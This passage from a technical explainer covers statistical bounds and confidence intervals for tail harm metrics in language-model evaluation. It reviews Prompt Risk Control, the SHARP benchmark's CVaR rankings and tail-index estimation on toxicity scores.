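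The Berk-Jones band is narrower in the tail. It sets the limit at each ordered score from that score's own sampling distribution, using the same error probability s for each score and making s small enough that all the limits hold simultaneously. At the highest score, the lower limit on the share of the distribution at or below that score is s^(1/n). For a 95% band, s must lie between 0.05/n and 0.05, so bounding the 99th percentile takes between 299 and 984 prompts.

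Snell and colleagues tested the bounds on an image-labelling task, using 500 validation images to choose among 500 classifier settings. The loss ranged from 0 to 1. The table shows averages over 1,000 trials, with the actual loss measured on other images. Kolmogorov-Smirnov is another constant-width band, nearly identical to DKW.

| Method | 90th percentile, guaranteed | 90th percentile, actual | Worst 10% average, guaranteed | Worst 10% average, actual |
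|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKW | 0.287 | 0.150 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.287 | 0.150 | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Ordered scores (binomial) | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.454 | 0.208 |
| Berk-Jones | 0.179 | 0.134 | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Berk-Jones, tail only | – | – | 0.419 | 0.207 |

Even the best guarantee for the worst 10% was twice the actual value. Choosing among 500 settings means dividing the 5% error probability by 500, which widens the margin to √(ln 10,000 / 1,000) = 9.6 percentage points. The method therefore assigned the maximum loss of 1 to 9.6 of the worst 10 percentage points, which accounts for almost all of the 0.971. With a single setting, the margin would have been 5.5 points, and the guarantee would still have been at least 0.55.

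The bounds are also conservative because they must hold for every possible distribution. In tests of a single setting on two other datasets, the guarantee for the average loss between the 60th and 90th percentiles failed in at most 0.5% of trials, though the method allowed up to 5%.

### Prompt Risk Control

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applies these bounds to language models to choose a system prompt, the standing instruction that accompanies every user query. The developer tries each candidate prompt on a validation set, computes an upper bound on the chosen tail metric, and discards any candidate whose bound exceeds a set limit. The developer can then use the same data to pick the most helpful of the remaining prompts.

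Their main experiment compared 20 system prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on 3,500 queries. They required the 92.5th percentile of toxicity to be at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, using the Berk-Jones band. The system prompt with the best helpfulness score exceeded the limit on held-out queries. The response it produced at the 92.5th percentile suggested a way to bomb a roller coaster. The system prompt the method selected stayed within the limit.

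Bounding the 92.5th percentile with 3,500 queries is much easier than bounding the 99th with 300, because about 260 queries lie above the first and only about three above the second. Choosing among 20 candidates also raises the minimum sample size, because each bound may fail only 0.25% of the time. The highest score then bounds the 99th percentile only if there are at least 597 queries (ln 0.0025 / ln 0.99), twice the usual 299. With 300 queries and 20 candidates, the DKW margin would be 10 points, too wide to bound even the 92.5th percentile.

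Zollo and colleagues also tried to use scored ordinary queries to bound the median toxicity on unscored red-team queries, which people had written to provoke harmful answers. They reweighted about 40,000 ordinary queries to resemble a similar number of red-team queries. The true median on the red-team queries was 0.00083. Without reweighting, the bound was 0.00078, slightly too low. With reweighting, the bound held, but at 0.0154 it was nearly 19 times the true value. A tail percentile would be even harder to bound, and a few hundred queries would leave little data for estimating the weights.

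In two news summarization tasks, typical losses were already 0.80 to 0.85 out of a maximum of 1, and the tail bounds were too close to 1 to be informative.

### Tighter bounds since then

Later work has tried to tighten the bounds. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on tumour segmentation, image labelling and emotion recognition, using 200 calibration examples and 500 test examples. Each method tuned a model so that the average of the worst 20% of losses would be at most 0.4 with 90% confidence.

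| Method | Trials in which the limit held | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered scores and Berk-Jones | 100% | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| Asymptotic (Chen and colleagues, 2025) | 84% | not reported |
| Occupancy-based | 93% to 96% | 0.08 to 0.14 |

The asymptotic method, developed for language models, adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the sample CVaR. It fell short on all three tasks. The older bounds always held, but they made the models far more cautious than the limit required.

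The occupancy-based method bounds the tail metric on a finite set of new examples. The 200 calibration losses divide the scale into 201 gaps, and every arrangement of the 500 new losses among those gaps is equally likely. For each arrangement, Shi and colleagues move every new loss to the top of its gap and calculate the tail metric. The bound is the value that 90% of arrangements do not exceed. There are too many arrangements to list, so they sample them at random.

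The highest of 300 scores is a simple example of such a guarantee. The 99th percentile of the next 500 scores is their sixth-highest, which exceeds the old maximum only if the six highest of all 800 scores are new. The probability of that is (500 × 499 × … × 495)/(800 × 799 × … × 795), or 5.9%. The old maximum is therefore a 94.1% upper bound for the 99th percentile of the next 500 scores. This is slightly less than the 95.1% for the population's 99th percentile, because the new prompts add sampling error.

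## The average of the worst 5%: SHARP's ranking of 11 models on 901 prompts

Unlike a percentile, CVaR depends on how bad the worst scores are, so a few extreme responses can dominate it. *SHARP* (Social Harm Analysis via Risk Profiles; Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compares 11 language models, mainly by CVaR, on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. The paper gives a bootstrap interval for every model, so readers can check how many of its comparisons the data support.

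### How SHARP scores a response

Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate each response without knowing which model wrote it. Each judge's ratings produce a number from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of harm: bias, unfairness, ethical problems and epistemic unreliability, which means unsound or misleading claims. The rest is arithmetic:

1. For each kind of harm, pool the three judges' numbers a, b and c into h = 0.2 × ln[(e^(5a) + e^(5b) + e^(5c))/3]. The result lies between their average and their maximum.
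2. Convert h to a log-risk, −ln(1 − h + 10⁻⁶).
3. Add the four log-risks to get the prompt's score.
4. Average the scores at or above the model's 95th percentile. With 901 prompts and no ties, that is the worst 46.

| Model | Mean score (95% interval) | CVaR, worst 5% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 [0.13, 0.19] | 1.69 [1.31, 2.00] |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 [0.40, 0.52] | 3.50 [3.15, 3.83] |
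| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 [0.39, 0.52] | 3.78 [3.30, 4.25] |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 [0.49, 0.63] | 3.87 [3.48, 4.27] |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 [0.51, 0.67] | 3.90 [3.34, 4.67] |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 [0.67, 0.83] | 4.52 [4.07, 4.94] |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 [1.11, 1.31] | 5.29 [4.95, 5.61] |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 [1.19, 1.41] | 5.73 [5.11, 6.49] |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 [1.20, 1.45] | 5.99 [5.28, 6.88] |
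| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.97 [1.82, 2.12] | 7.93 [6.65, 9.33] |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.15 [2.00, 2.31] | 8.40 [6.89, 10.17] |

For Llama-3.1-405B, the interval for the CVaR is more than ten times as wide as its interval for the mean. Across the 11 models, this ratio ranges from about 3 to 13.

These are percentile bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples of the prompts. They treat the prompts as independent and the judges as fixed. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also among the models under test. Dropping either one from the panel changes the order of 3 of the 55 pairs of models, which gives a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.891 with the original ranking.

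### The variance of CVaR

Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, published a simple large-sample formula for the variance of a sample CVaR, which actuaries call the conditional tail expectation or CTE. Let α be the level (0.95 for the worst 5%), q the quantile at that level, C the CVaR and V the variance of the scores above q. Then

variance of the sample CVaR ≈ [V + α(C − q)²] / ((1 − α)n)

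The shortest derivation starts from a way of writing CVaR as a minimum, which Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) use in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*:

C = the minimum over x of { x + E[(S − x)⁺]/(1 − α) }

Here S is a score and (S − x)⁺ is the amount by which it exceeds x, or zero if it doesn't.

1. The minimum occurs at x = q. A curve is flat at its minimum, so a small error in estimating q has almost no effect on the result. In a large sample, the sample CVaR therefore behaves like q plus the average of (S − q)⁺/(1 − α), with the true q.
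2. That is an ordinary average of n independent terms, so its variance is Var[(S − q)⁺] / ((1 − α)²n).
3. The excess (S − q)⁺ is zero with probability α. Otherwise it has mean C − q and variance V. Its overall variance is therefore (1 − α)V + α(1 − α)(C − q)².
4. Dividing by (1 − α)²n gives the formula.

The first term, V, reflects how much the bad scores differ from one another. The second term reflects random variation in how many sampled prompts fall in the population's worst 5%.

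For exponential scores with a mean of 1, the amount by which scores exceed any threshold is also exponential with a mean of 1. So V = 1 and C − q = 1, and n times the variance of the CVaR estimate is (1 + 0.95)/0.05 = 39, compared with 1 for the mean. The standard error of the CVaR is therefore √39, or 6.2, times that of the mean, and matching the precision of a mean from 100 prompts would take 3,900 prompts. But the CVaR itself (ln 20 + 1 = 4.0) is four times the mean, so equal percentage precision takes only 39/4.0² = 2.4 times as many prompts.

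In the exponential case, CVaR has a lower variance than the percentile at the same score. The CVaR is 4.0, which is the 98.2nd percentile, and by the formula in the previous section, n times the variance of that percentile is 0.982/0.018, or about 53. The CVaR formula also contains no density, which is the hardest part of the percentile's error bars to estimate. Heinemann and Telg (2018) make the same point in *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall*.

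Treating the worst 46 scores as a sample of their own and dividing their standard deviation by √46 understates the standard error, because it leaves out the second term. In the exponential case this gives 20 instead of 39, so the interval is √(20/39) = 72% as wide as it should be, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 84% of the time even in large samples.

### Two distributions with the same CVaR

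The formula depends on V, which is hard to estimate. *Interval Estimation of Actuarial Risk Measures* (Kaiser and Brazauskas, 2006) bases its coverage study on distributions that are difficult to tell apart. One is an exponential that starts at 1 with a scale of 0.277. Another is a Pareto distribution in which the share above x is x^(−5.5). Both have a CVaR of 2.107 for the worst 5%, and the upper tails of their plotted densities look virtually identical.

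The means are about equally easy to estimate, but the CVaRs are not:

| | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| n × variance of the sample mean | 0.0767 | 0.0776 |
| Variance of scores above q (V) | 0.0767 | 0.2307 |
| C − q | 0.277 | 0.383 |
| n × variance of the sample CVaR | 2.99 | 7.40 |
| Standard error of the CVaR, n = 250 | 0.109 | 0.172 |

If an evaluator assumed an exponential distribution when the Pareto was correct, their 95% intervals would have about 79% coverage, because 1.96 × 0.109 is 1.25 true standard errors. Kaiser and Brazauskas used samples of 25 to 250, where 5% is between 1 and 13 observations. They conclude that intervals perform satisfactorily when the analyst knows the approximate distribution and uses an estimator that resists outliers. Evaluators rarely know the approximate distribution of a judge's scores.

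The variance must also be finite. Zitikis (2009), in *The actuarial CTE risk measure for heavy-tailed losses*, states the large-sample theorem for scores with a finite second moment and treats heavier tails separately. For a Pareto-type tail, the variance is infinite once the tail index ξ reaches 1/2, although the CVaR stays finite until ξ reaches 1. Scores with an upper limit always have a finite variance, but it can be large enough to make the normal approximation poor in a sample of a few hundred.

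### Bias and skew

The sample CVaR is too low on average because it is calculated by choosing the x that makes the expression in the minimum formula smallest for that particular sample. The result can be no higher than the expression's value at the true quantile, which would be right on average. *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* proves that no unbiased estimator exists unless one assumes a particular family of distributions.

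The bias has an exact form for exponential scores. The expected average of the k highest of n scores is 1 + 1/(k + 1) + 1/(k + 2) + … + 1/n, compared with a true value of 3.996:

| Prompts | Scores in the worst 5% | Expected sample CVaR | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3.598 | 10% |
| 100 | 5 | 3.904 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 15 | 3.964 | 0.8% |

With 300 prompts, the shortfall of 0.03 is less than a tenth of the standard error of 0.36, so bias alone would barely affect coverage.

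Skew is a bigger problem. Suppose one prompt in 901 would provoke an exceptionally bad response. A random sample of 901 prompts contains none of these with probability (1 − 1/901)^901, or 37%. The CVaR estimate from such a sample is too low, and its estimated standard error is too small because the worst scores vary less in the sample than in the population. The interval is therefore too short and centered too low, so it tends to fall below the true value and make the model look safer than it is. Samples with too many extreme prompts give high estimates, but their intervals are also wide and usually still include the true value.

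### Coverage in published experiments

Heinemann and Telg measured this imbalance on simulated financial returns with moderately heavy tails. The ranges below are for the ordinary percentile bootstrap with a target of 90%, across two versions of the simulation with 2,000 runs each.

| Worst share | Observations | Expected number in the tail | Coverage | True value above the interval | True value below it |
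|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 79–81% | 19% | 1% |
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 85–86% | 12% | 2% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 89% | 8–9% | 3% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 87–88% | 10% | 3% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 90% | 6–7% | 3–4% |

Coverage depends much more on the number of tail observations than on the total sample size. Fifty tail observations give nearly the same coverage whether the sample size is 1,000 or 5,000. An evaluation of 300 prompts that reports the worst 5% has 15 tail observations, which would put it between the second and third rows.

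With 46 tail prompts, SHARP is closest to the fourth row. In that setting, intervals with a 95% target, the same as SHARP's, contained the true value about 93.4% of the time. The true value was above the interval 5.4% of the time and below it 1.2% of the time, so SHARP's intervals are reasonable, though their upper ends are probably somewhat low. The comparison is rough because the simulated returns depend on one another and the method must also estimate their changing volatility.

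Duchi and colleagues tested CVaR intervals on independent data, with a target coverage of 95% and 1,250 runs at each sample size. For a mixture of normal distributions, the asymptotic interval came close to the target, covering the true CVaR 94.4% of the time with 100 observations and 94.7% with 1,000. For heavy-tailed mixtures, in which the share of values beyond t falls as t⁻³, they compared the asymptotic interval with a generalized empirical likelihood interval. The endpoints of the latter are the lowest and highest CVaR that can be produced by slightly reweighting the observed scores.

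| Observations (heavy tail) | Asymptotic | Empirical likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 46% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 98.5% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 94.7% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 94.3% | 94% |

The two methods agree in very large samples but erred in opposite directions in small ones. Duchi and colleagues attribute the empirical likelihood interval's low coverage to the downward bias of the estimate. Like the bootstrap, the empirical likelihood method can't put weight on scores worse than any in the sample. The asymptotic interval's 100% coverage means it was wider than necessary. Duchi and colleagues don't state the tail share they used, so readers can't tell from the table how many tail observations a heavy-tailed score requires.

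In *Summary of “Variance of the CTE Estimator”* (2008), Manistre and Hancock warn that no set of formulas for CVaR is guaranteed to work in all circumstances, because the estimate's distribution depends on the sample size and the population.

### How the scoring formula makes the tail

SHARP's scores have a heavy upper tail partly because of the logarithm in step 2. A pooled harm score of 0.5 becomes a log-risk of 0.69, 0.9 becomes 2.3 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. A score of 1 would become infinite, but the added constant of 10⁻⁶ limits it to −ln(10⁻⁶) = 13.8.

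That ceiling depends on the constant Abhishek and colleagues chose. It would be 9.2 with 10⁻⁴ and 20.7 with 10⁻⁹. One saturated dimension on one prompt can raise the CVaR by up to 13.8/46 = 0.30, more than the 0.28 gap between the second- and third-place models (3.50 and 3.78).

The score is also very sensitive to small disagreements near the top of the scale. Suppose all three judges give one kind of harm a 1. If one judge changes to 0.9, the pooled score drops to 0.972 and the log-risk drops from 13.8 to 3.6. If all three start at 0.5 and one changes to 0.4, the log-risk falls by 0.05. The same change by one judge lowers the log-risk almost 190 times as much at the top of the scale as in the middle.

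Bias is the dimension most likely to saturate, because SHARP multiplies a judge's bias score by up to 1.5 if the bias is explicit or affects several identities at once, then caps the result at 1. Bias also contributes the largest share of the CVaR for both Llama models, which have the widest intervals. Saturation is a plausible explanation for that width, but it is unconfirmed because the published tables do not show how many prompts reached the cap.

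The paper gives a second expression for a prompt's total score, −ln(1 − H + 10⁻⁶), where 1 − H is the product of the four values of 1 − h. It presents the two as equal. They nearly are for ordinary scores, but they diverge in the tail:

| Four pooled harm scores | Sum of four log-risks | Second expression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 55.3 | 13.8 |

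The paper's breakdown of CVaR by type of harm has a related problem. The shares should add up to 1 by construction, but those for the two Llama models add up to 0.989 and 0.987. Rounding could explain a gap of at most 0.002.

A deeper problem is that an average depends on the distances between scores. Abhishek and colleagues describe the scores as ordinal, meaning that a higher score indicates more harm but the distances have no fixed meaning. The choice of scale can therefore change a ranking, as it does in their results. On the log scale, Qwen3-235B has a slightly worse CVaR than Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.895 against 3.868). On the untransformed scale H, which puts the prompts in essentially the same order, Gemini is slightly worse (0.971 against 0.967). Both differences are tiny. Ranking models by a percentile avoids this problem, because any increasing transformation preserves the order of the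 models' percentiles.

Abhishek and colleagues did not vary the constant, but they did test other choices. The ranking stayed the same when they made the pooling of judges' scores more or less sensitive to the harshest judge, and only one pair of models changed order when they used the worst 10% or 2.5% instead of 5%.

### Which models the data can separate

To compare two models, SHARP applies the same resample of the prompts to both, then calculates an interval for the difference in CVaR. This is the right procedure. If some prompts are hard for every model, a sample with many of them raises both CVaRs, and taking the difference removes that shared error.

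In practice, the pairing helped little. The table shows the six pairs that the paper selected as the most ambiguous, the only ones for which it prints an interval. The last column gives the width each interval would have if the two models' estimates were independent, √(w₁² + w₂²), where w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the models' own intervals.

| Pair | Difference in CVaR (95% interval) | Width | Width if independent |
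|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B | −0.028 [−0.886, 0.645] | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.086 [−0.728, 0.535] | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen3-235B | −0.113 [−1.013, 0.618] | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, Mistral Large | −0.253 [−1.181, 0.705] | 1.89 | 2.12 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, gpt-oss-120b | 0.449 [−0.229, 1.250] | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.463 [−1.360, 2.437] | 3.80 | 4.23 |

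Pairing narrowed the interval by at most 11%, probably because the models' worst responses mostly come from different prompts. Differences between prompts account for only 26% of the variance in scores, and differences between models account for 14%. Neither explains the remaining 60%.

The paper reports that 44 of the 55 pairs are separable, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, but it does not correct this count for multiple comparisons. If all 11 models had the same CVaR, 55 such tests would produce 2.75 false separations on average. The paper does apply a standard correction, Holm's method, to a different test that compares the models prompt by prompt. This method tests the most significant pair at 5%/55, the next at 5%/54 and so on, and stops at the first pair that is not significant.

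The published intervals allow a rough version of the same correction for CVaR. If we treat the estimates as normal and independent, the standard error of each difference is about √(w₁² + w₂²)/3.92, where w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the two models' intervals. By this calculation, 44 pairs differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, the same number as in the paper. Holm's method leaves 36. The eight it removes are GPT-4o's differences from four of its neighbours in the ranking and all four comparisons of DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large with the Llamas.

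### Does the tail change the ranking?

SHARP argues for CVaR on the grounds that averages hide differences in the tail. It claims in its abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure, but its results table has no such pair. Among pairs of models with means within 30% of each other, the largest difference in CVaR is 16%, between Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o.

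The paper also presents gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a "decision flip", a pair with nearly identical means whose CVaRs lead to a different risk ordering. But the interval for their difference, [−0.229, 1.250], includes zero, and the paper's own table ranks gpt-oss-120b seventh and DeepSeek-Chat eighth by both mean and CVaR.

Ranking all 11 models by mean gives the same order as ranking them by CVaR, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap second and third place. SHARP describes these two as differing "meaningfully" in CVaR. If their estimates are about as independent as those in the table above, the interval for the difference is roughly 0.28 ± 0.58. This includes zero, so the data do not establish the swap.

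For these models and prompts, the mean produced almost the same ranking as CVaR, with much less statistical error. This doesn't make CVaR a poor measure of harm, because it measures average harm in the worst 5% of results, which the mean doesn't, even when the two rank models the same way.

An earlier paper, *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023), compares models at every tail share at once. One model dominates another if the average of its worst results is at least as good at every share, including the worst 1%, the worst 5% and the full 100%, where the average is the ordinary mean. By this definition, neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor Gemini 1.5 Pro dominates the other in SHARP's estimates, because Claude has the better mean and Gemini has the better CVaR.

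Because such crossings are common, Nitsure and colleagues measure how badly each model violates dominance over each of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rank the models by their average violation. They prove a central limit theorem for the violation measure, estimate its variance with the bootstrap and adjust the confidence level for the number of pairs. SHARP's count of separable pairs has no such adjustment. Their running example uses 5,000 samples, so the worst 5% contains 250 results, more than five times as many as in SHARP. It is also a clearer example of a tail changing a ranking. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common benchmark summary based on how often a model beats the others, but close to last by the measures that account for the whole distribution.

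### Tiers and tolerances

Abhishek and colleagues advise against reading their results as a strict ranking and propose risk tiers instead, which is sensible given how wide the intervals are. But in the main text they assign tiers by whether the models' intervals overlap, although they correctly warn in their appendix that overlap is not a valid test of whether two models differ.

Grouping models by overlapping intervals also fails to produce consistent tiers. Qwen3-235B's interval, 3.34 to 4.67, overlaps with those of both Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.15 to 3.83) and GPT-4o (4.07 to 4.94). Qwen could share a tier with either, but a tier with all three would treat Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o as interchangeable even though their intervals don't overlap.

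For deployment decisions, SHARP suggests setting a maximum tolerable CVaR and excluding every model above it. This avoids ranking the models, but the paper applies the limit to the point estimate. With a limit of 4, five models would pass. If the evaluator instead required the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 4, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would pass. Gemini's upper end is 3.83, which is a narrow margin given that these intervals tend to end too low.

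## Estimating how heavy the tail is: toxicity scores of four models

Two models can have the same CVaR even if one model's worst scores all lie close to that average and the other model occasionally has a score far beyond it. The tail index ξ measures this difference. It also determines whether the error bars on a CVaR can be trusted, because when ξ exceeds 1/2 the variance of the scores is infinite and the theory behind both the asymptotic interval and the bootstrap no longer holds.

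### Infinite variance and the bootstrap

Athreya (1987) proved in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* that the ordinary bootstrap of a mean can fail when the variance is infinite. Usually, the distribution of resampled means approaches the true sampling distribution as the sample grows. With infinite variance, it approaches a random limit, so two evaluators with equally large samples from the same population can get bootstrap distributions of different widths.

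The few highest scores cause this. Suppose the share of scores above x is x^(−1.5), which gives a ξ of 2/3. The highest of n scores is then typically around n^(2/3), and the error in the sum of all n scores is of the same order, however large n is. A resample may omit the top score or include it several times, so the spread of the resampled means depends heavily on how large that score happened to be. *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Hall, 1990) showed that a few extreme values determine the bootstrap distribution when it fails to converge.

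Subsampling fixes the inconsistency, but it gives much wider intervals, as Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013) point out in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) proposes resampling from a partly parametric model instead of the raw data.

CVaR has the same problem because, in a large sample, it behaves like an average. Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, prove that its normal approximation requires little more than finite variance in the tail. The approximation holds even if the density is zero at the quantile, which would invalidate the usual confidence interval for a percentile.

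This failure can affect only scores without an upper limit, such as a reward model's raw output. But even with finite variance, a heavy tail can put coverage far from its nominal level at realistic sample sizes.

Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, tested the bootstrap on the probability that a sum of random inputs exceeds a high level. An evaluator would face a similar problem when estimating the chance that total harm over many conversations exceeds a limit. The true probability was around 1 in 100,000, and they ran 100 trials at each sample size. With normally distributed inputs, the 95% intervals contained the true probability in more than 90% of trials at every sample size from 100 to 10,000. They also tested inputs from a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has finite variance and a ξ of 0.25. For these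 inputs they used sample sizes from 10,000 to 10 million, and coverage was far too low at every size below 10 million.

A sum of heavy-tailed inputs usually becomes extreme because one input is enormous. If the sample contains no such input, the estimate is close to zero and the interval is narrow. A sum of normal inputs becomes extreme when many inputs are moderately high, and even a small sample contains moderately high values. The intervals for normal inputs were valid but not necessarily useful, since with 100 observations they were about 10,000 times as wide as the probability being estimated.

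### Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution

The usual way to estimate ξ is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the exceedances. In the 1970s, James Pickands, A. A. Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved that this distribution approximates the upper tail of almost any continuous distribution, if the threshold is high enough. If a score exceeds the threshold u, the probability that it does so by at most y is approximately

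G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−y/σ).

| ξ | Share of exceedances more than 5σ above u | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0% | No score can exceed u + 5σ |
| 0 | 0.7% | Exponential tail |
| 0.25 | 3.9% | Heavy tail, finite variance |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | Infinite variance, finite CVaR |
| 1 | 16.7% | Infinite CVaR |

The fit has four steps:

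1. Choose a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of the scores.
2. Subtract it from every score above it.
3. Find the ξ and σ that make these excesses most likely.
4. Calculate the standard error of ξ, which is (1 + ξ)/√k for k exceedances. Richard Smith derived this formula in 1987 for ξ above −1/2.

With 300 prompts, 15 scores exceed a threshold set at the 95th percentile. If the estimated ξ is zero, its standard error is 1/√15 = 0.26, and the 95% interval runs from −0.51 to 0.51. The data would be compatible with either a hard upper limit or infinite variance.

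A lower threshold gives more exceedances, but the generalized Pareto distribution may fit them less well. Huang and colleagues showed the danger by adding a fitted tail to their bootstrap for the t-distributed inputs. When they fitted the top 5% of observations by maximum likelihood, coverage was 27% with 100,000 observations and zero with a million, because the larger sample narrowed the interval around the wrong value. With a million observations, fitting only the top 0.5% gave 97% coverage. Each coverage figure comes from 30 trials.

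### How many prompts a comparison needs

To compare two models, an evaluator needs the standard error of the difference between their tail indices. If each has k exceedances and a similar ξ, this is (1 + ξ)√(2/k). A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ if Δ is at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which requires

k ≥ 2 × 2.80² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ².

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, uses this bound to plan a comparison of language models. For ξ near zero and a difference of 0.10, k is about 1,570. Since 5% of scores lie above the 95th percentile, reaching that k takes 31,400 prompts per model.

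| Prompts per model | Exceedances | 95% margin for one model's ξ | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | ±0.51 | 1.02 |
| 2,000 | 100 | ±0.20 | 0.40 |
| 31,400 | 1,570 | ±0.05 | 0.10 |
| 125,600 | 6,280 | ±0.02 | 0.05 |

With 300 prompts, the smallest detectable difference is about as large as the gap between an exponential tail and one with an infinite CVaR. The formula is only a rough guide with 15 exceedances, but refining it would not make a comparison of this size informative.

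The bound covers a single comparison. Four models make six pairs, and dividing the 5% error rate among them raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.64. This increases the requirement to about 2,420 exceedances, or 48,400 prompts, per model.

### Three false signals in the toxicity scores

Zhou asked whether the tail index provides information that the mean and the CVaR do not. Zhou gave 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to each of four open models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters). Each model generated one completion per prompt, and a classifier called Detoxify gave each completion a toxicity probability between 0 and 1.

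Before the full runs, Zhou set conditions for claiming that two models differ in tail shape:

- The models must be nearly equal in mean score and in the average of their worst 10%.
- Each must have at least 500 exceedances.
- A goodness-of-fit test (Anderson-Darling) must not reject the generalized Pareto distribution.
- Moving the threshold by two percentile points must change each estimate of ξ by less than 0.05.
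- The two estimates must differ by more than 0.10, and their 95% intervals must not overlap.

A pilot with 2,000 prompts compared Qwen with a version of itself that had random noise added to its inputs. The estimated ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with a moderate amount, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The pilot data had comfortably passed the goodness-of-fit test, but this test checks only whether the fitted curve has a suitable shape, not how precise the estimate of ξ is. By the formula above, the pilot difference had a standard error of about 1.83 × √(2/100) = 0.26, so sampling error alone could easily have produced it. The two intervals also overlapped widely, so the claim of a difference would also have failed the last condition.

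The estimates near 0.9 were misleading. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the four models' estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. The highest, for Mistral-Nemo, would imply an infinite average, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the same model's estimate was −1.01. Zhou attributes these estimates to scores piling up at the upper limit of the scale. Of Mistral-Nemo's scores above its 99th percentile, 14% were above 0.9.

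Below that limit, the shape of the probability scale can also make a light tail look heavy. Detoxify converts a raw output, the logit, into a probability s, and the logit equals ln(s/(1 − s)). When s is small, s is roughly e raised to the logit. Suppose the logits have a light, exponential tail with an average excess of σ over the threshold. Until the scores approach 1, the share of probabilities above x then falls as x^(−1/σ), which looks like a heavy tail with ξ = σ.

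Zhou converted the scores back to logits and fitted the tails again. At the 99th percentile, the estimates of ξ ranged from −0.18 to −0.004, and all four fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. On the probability scale at the 95th percentile, the test had rejected three of the four fits but not Qwen's, whose ξ of 0.91 was spurious.

The logit scale has its own weakness, because it magnifies small differences between scores near 1. Detoxify gave 0.9951 to a rant about a football club, 0.9956 to a fictional death threat and 0.9978 to a quoted argument between passengers. As logits, these are 5.3, 5.4 and 6.1. On this scale, the quoted argument looks clearly worse than the death threat, and the fitted tail depends on such gaps.

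Another option is to keep the bounded scale and rule out positive values of ξ. Meivar and Avidan (2026) do this in *Web Scale on a Budget* to evaluate image search, where similarity scores cannot exceed 1. They estimate how often a random image would outrank the correct one among 100 million. For the model they examined most closely, the final accuracy metric was off by 0.005 with a sample of 50,000 images, 0.09 with 10,000 and 0.15 with 5,000. Each fit used about 200 exceedances, which made up the top 0.4% of the 50,000-image sample but the top 4% of the 5,000-image sample, so the number of exceedances alone did not ensure accuracy.

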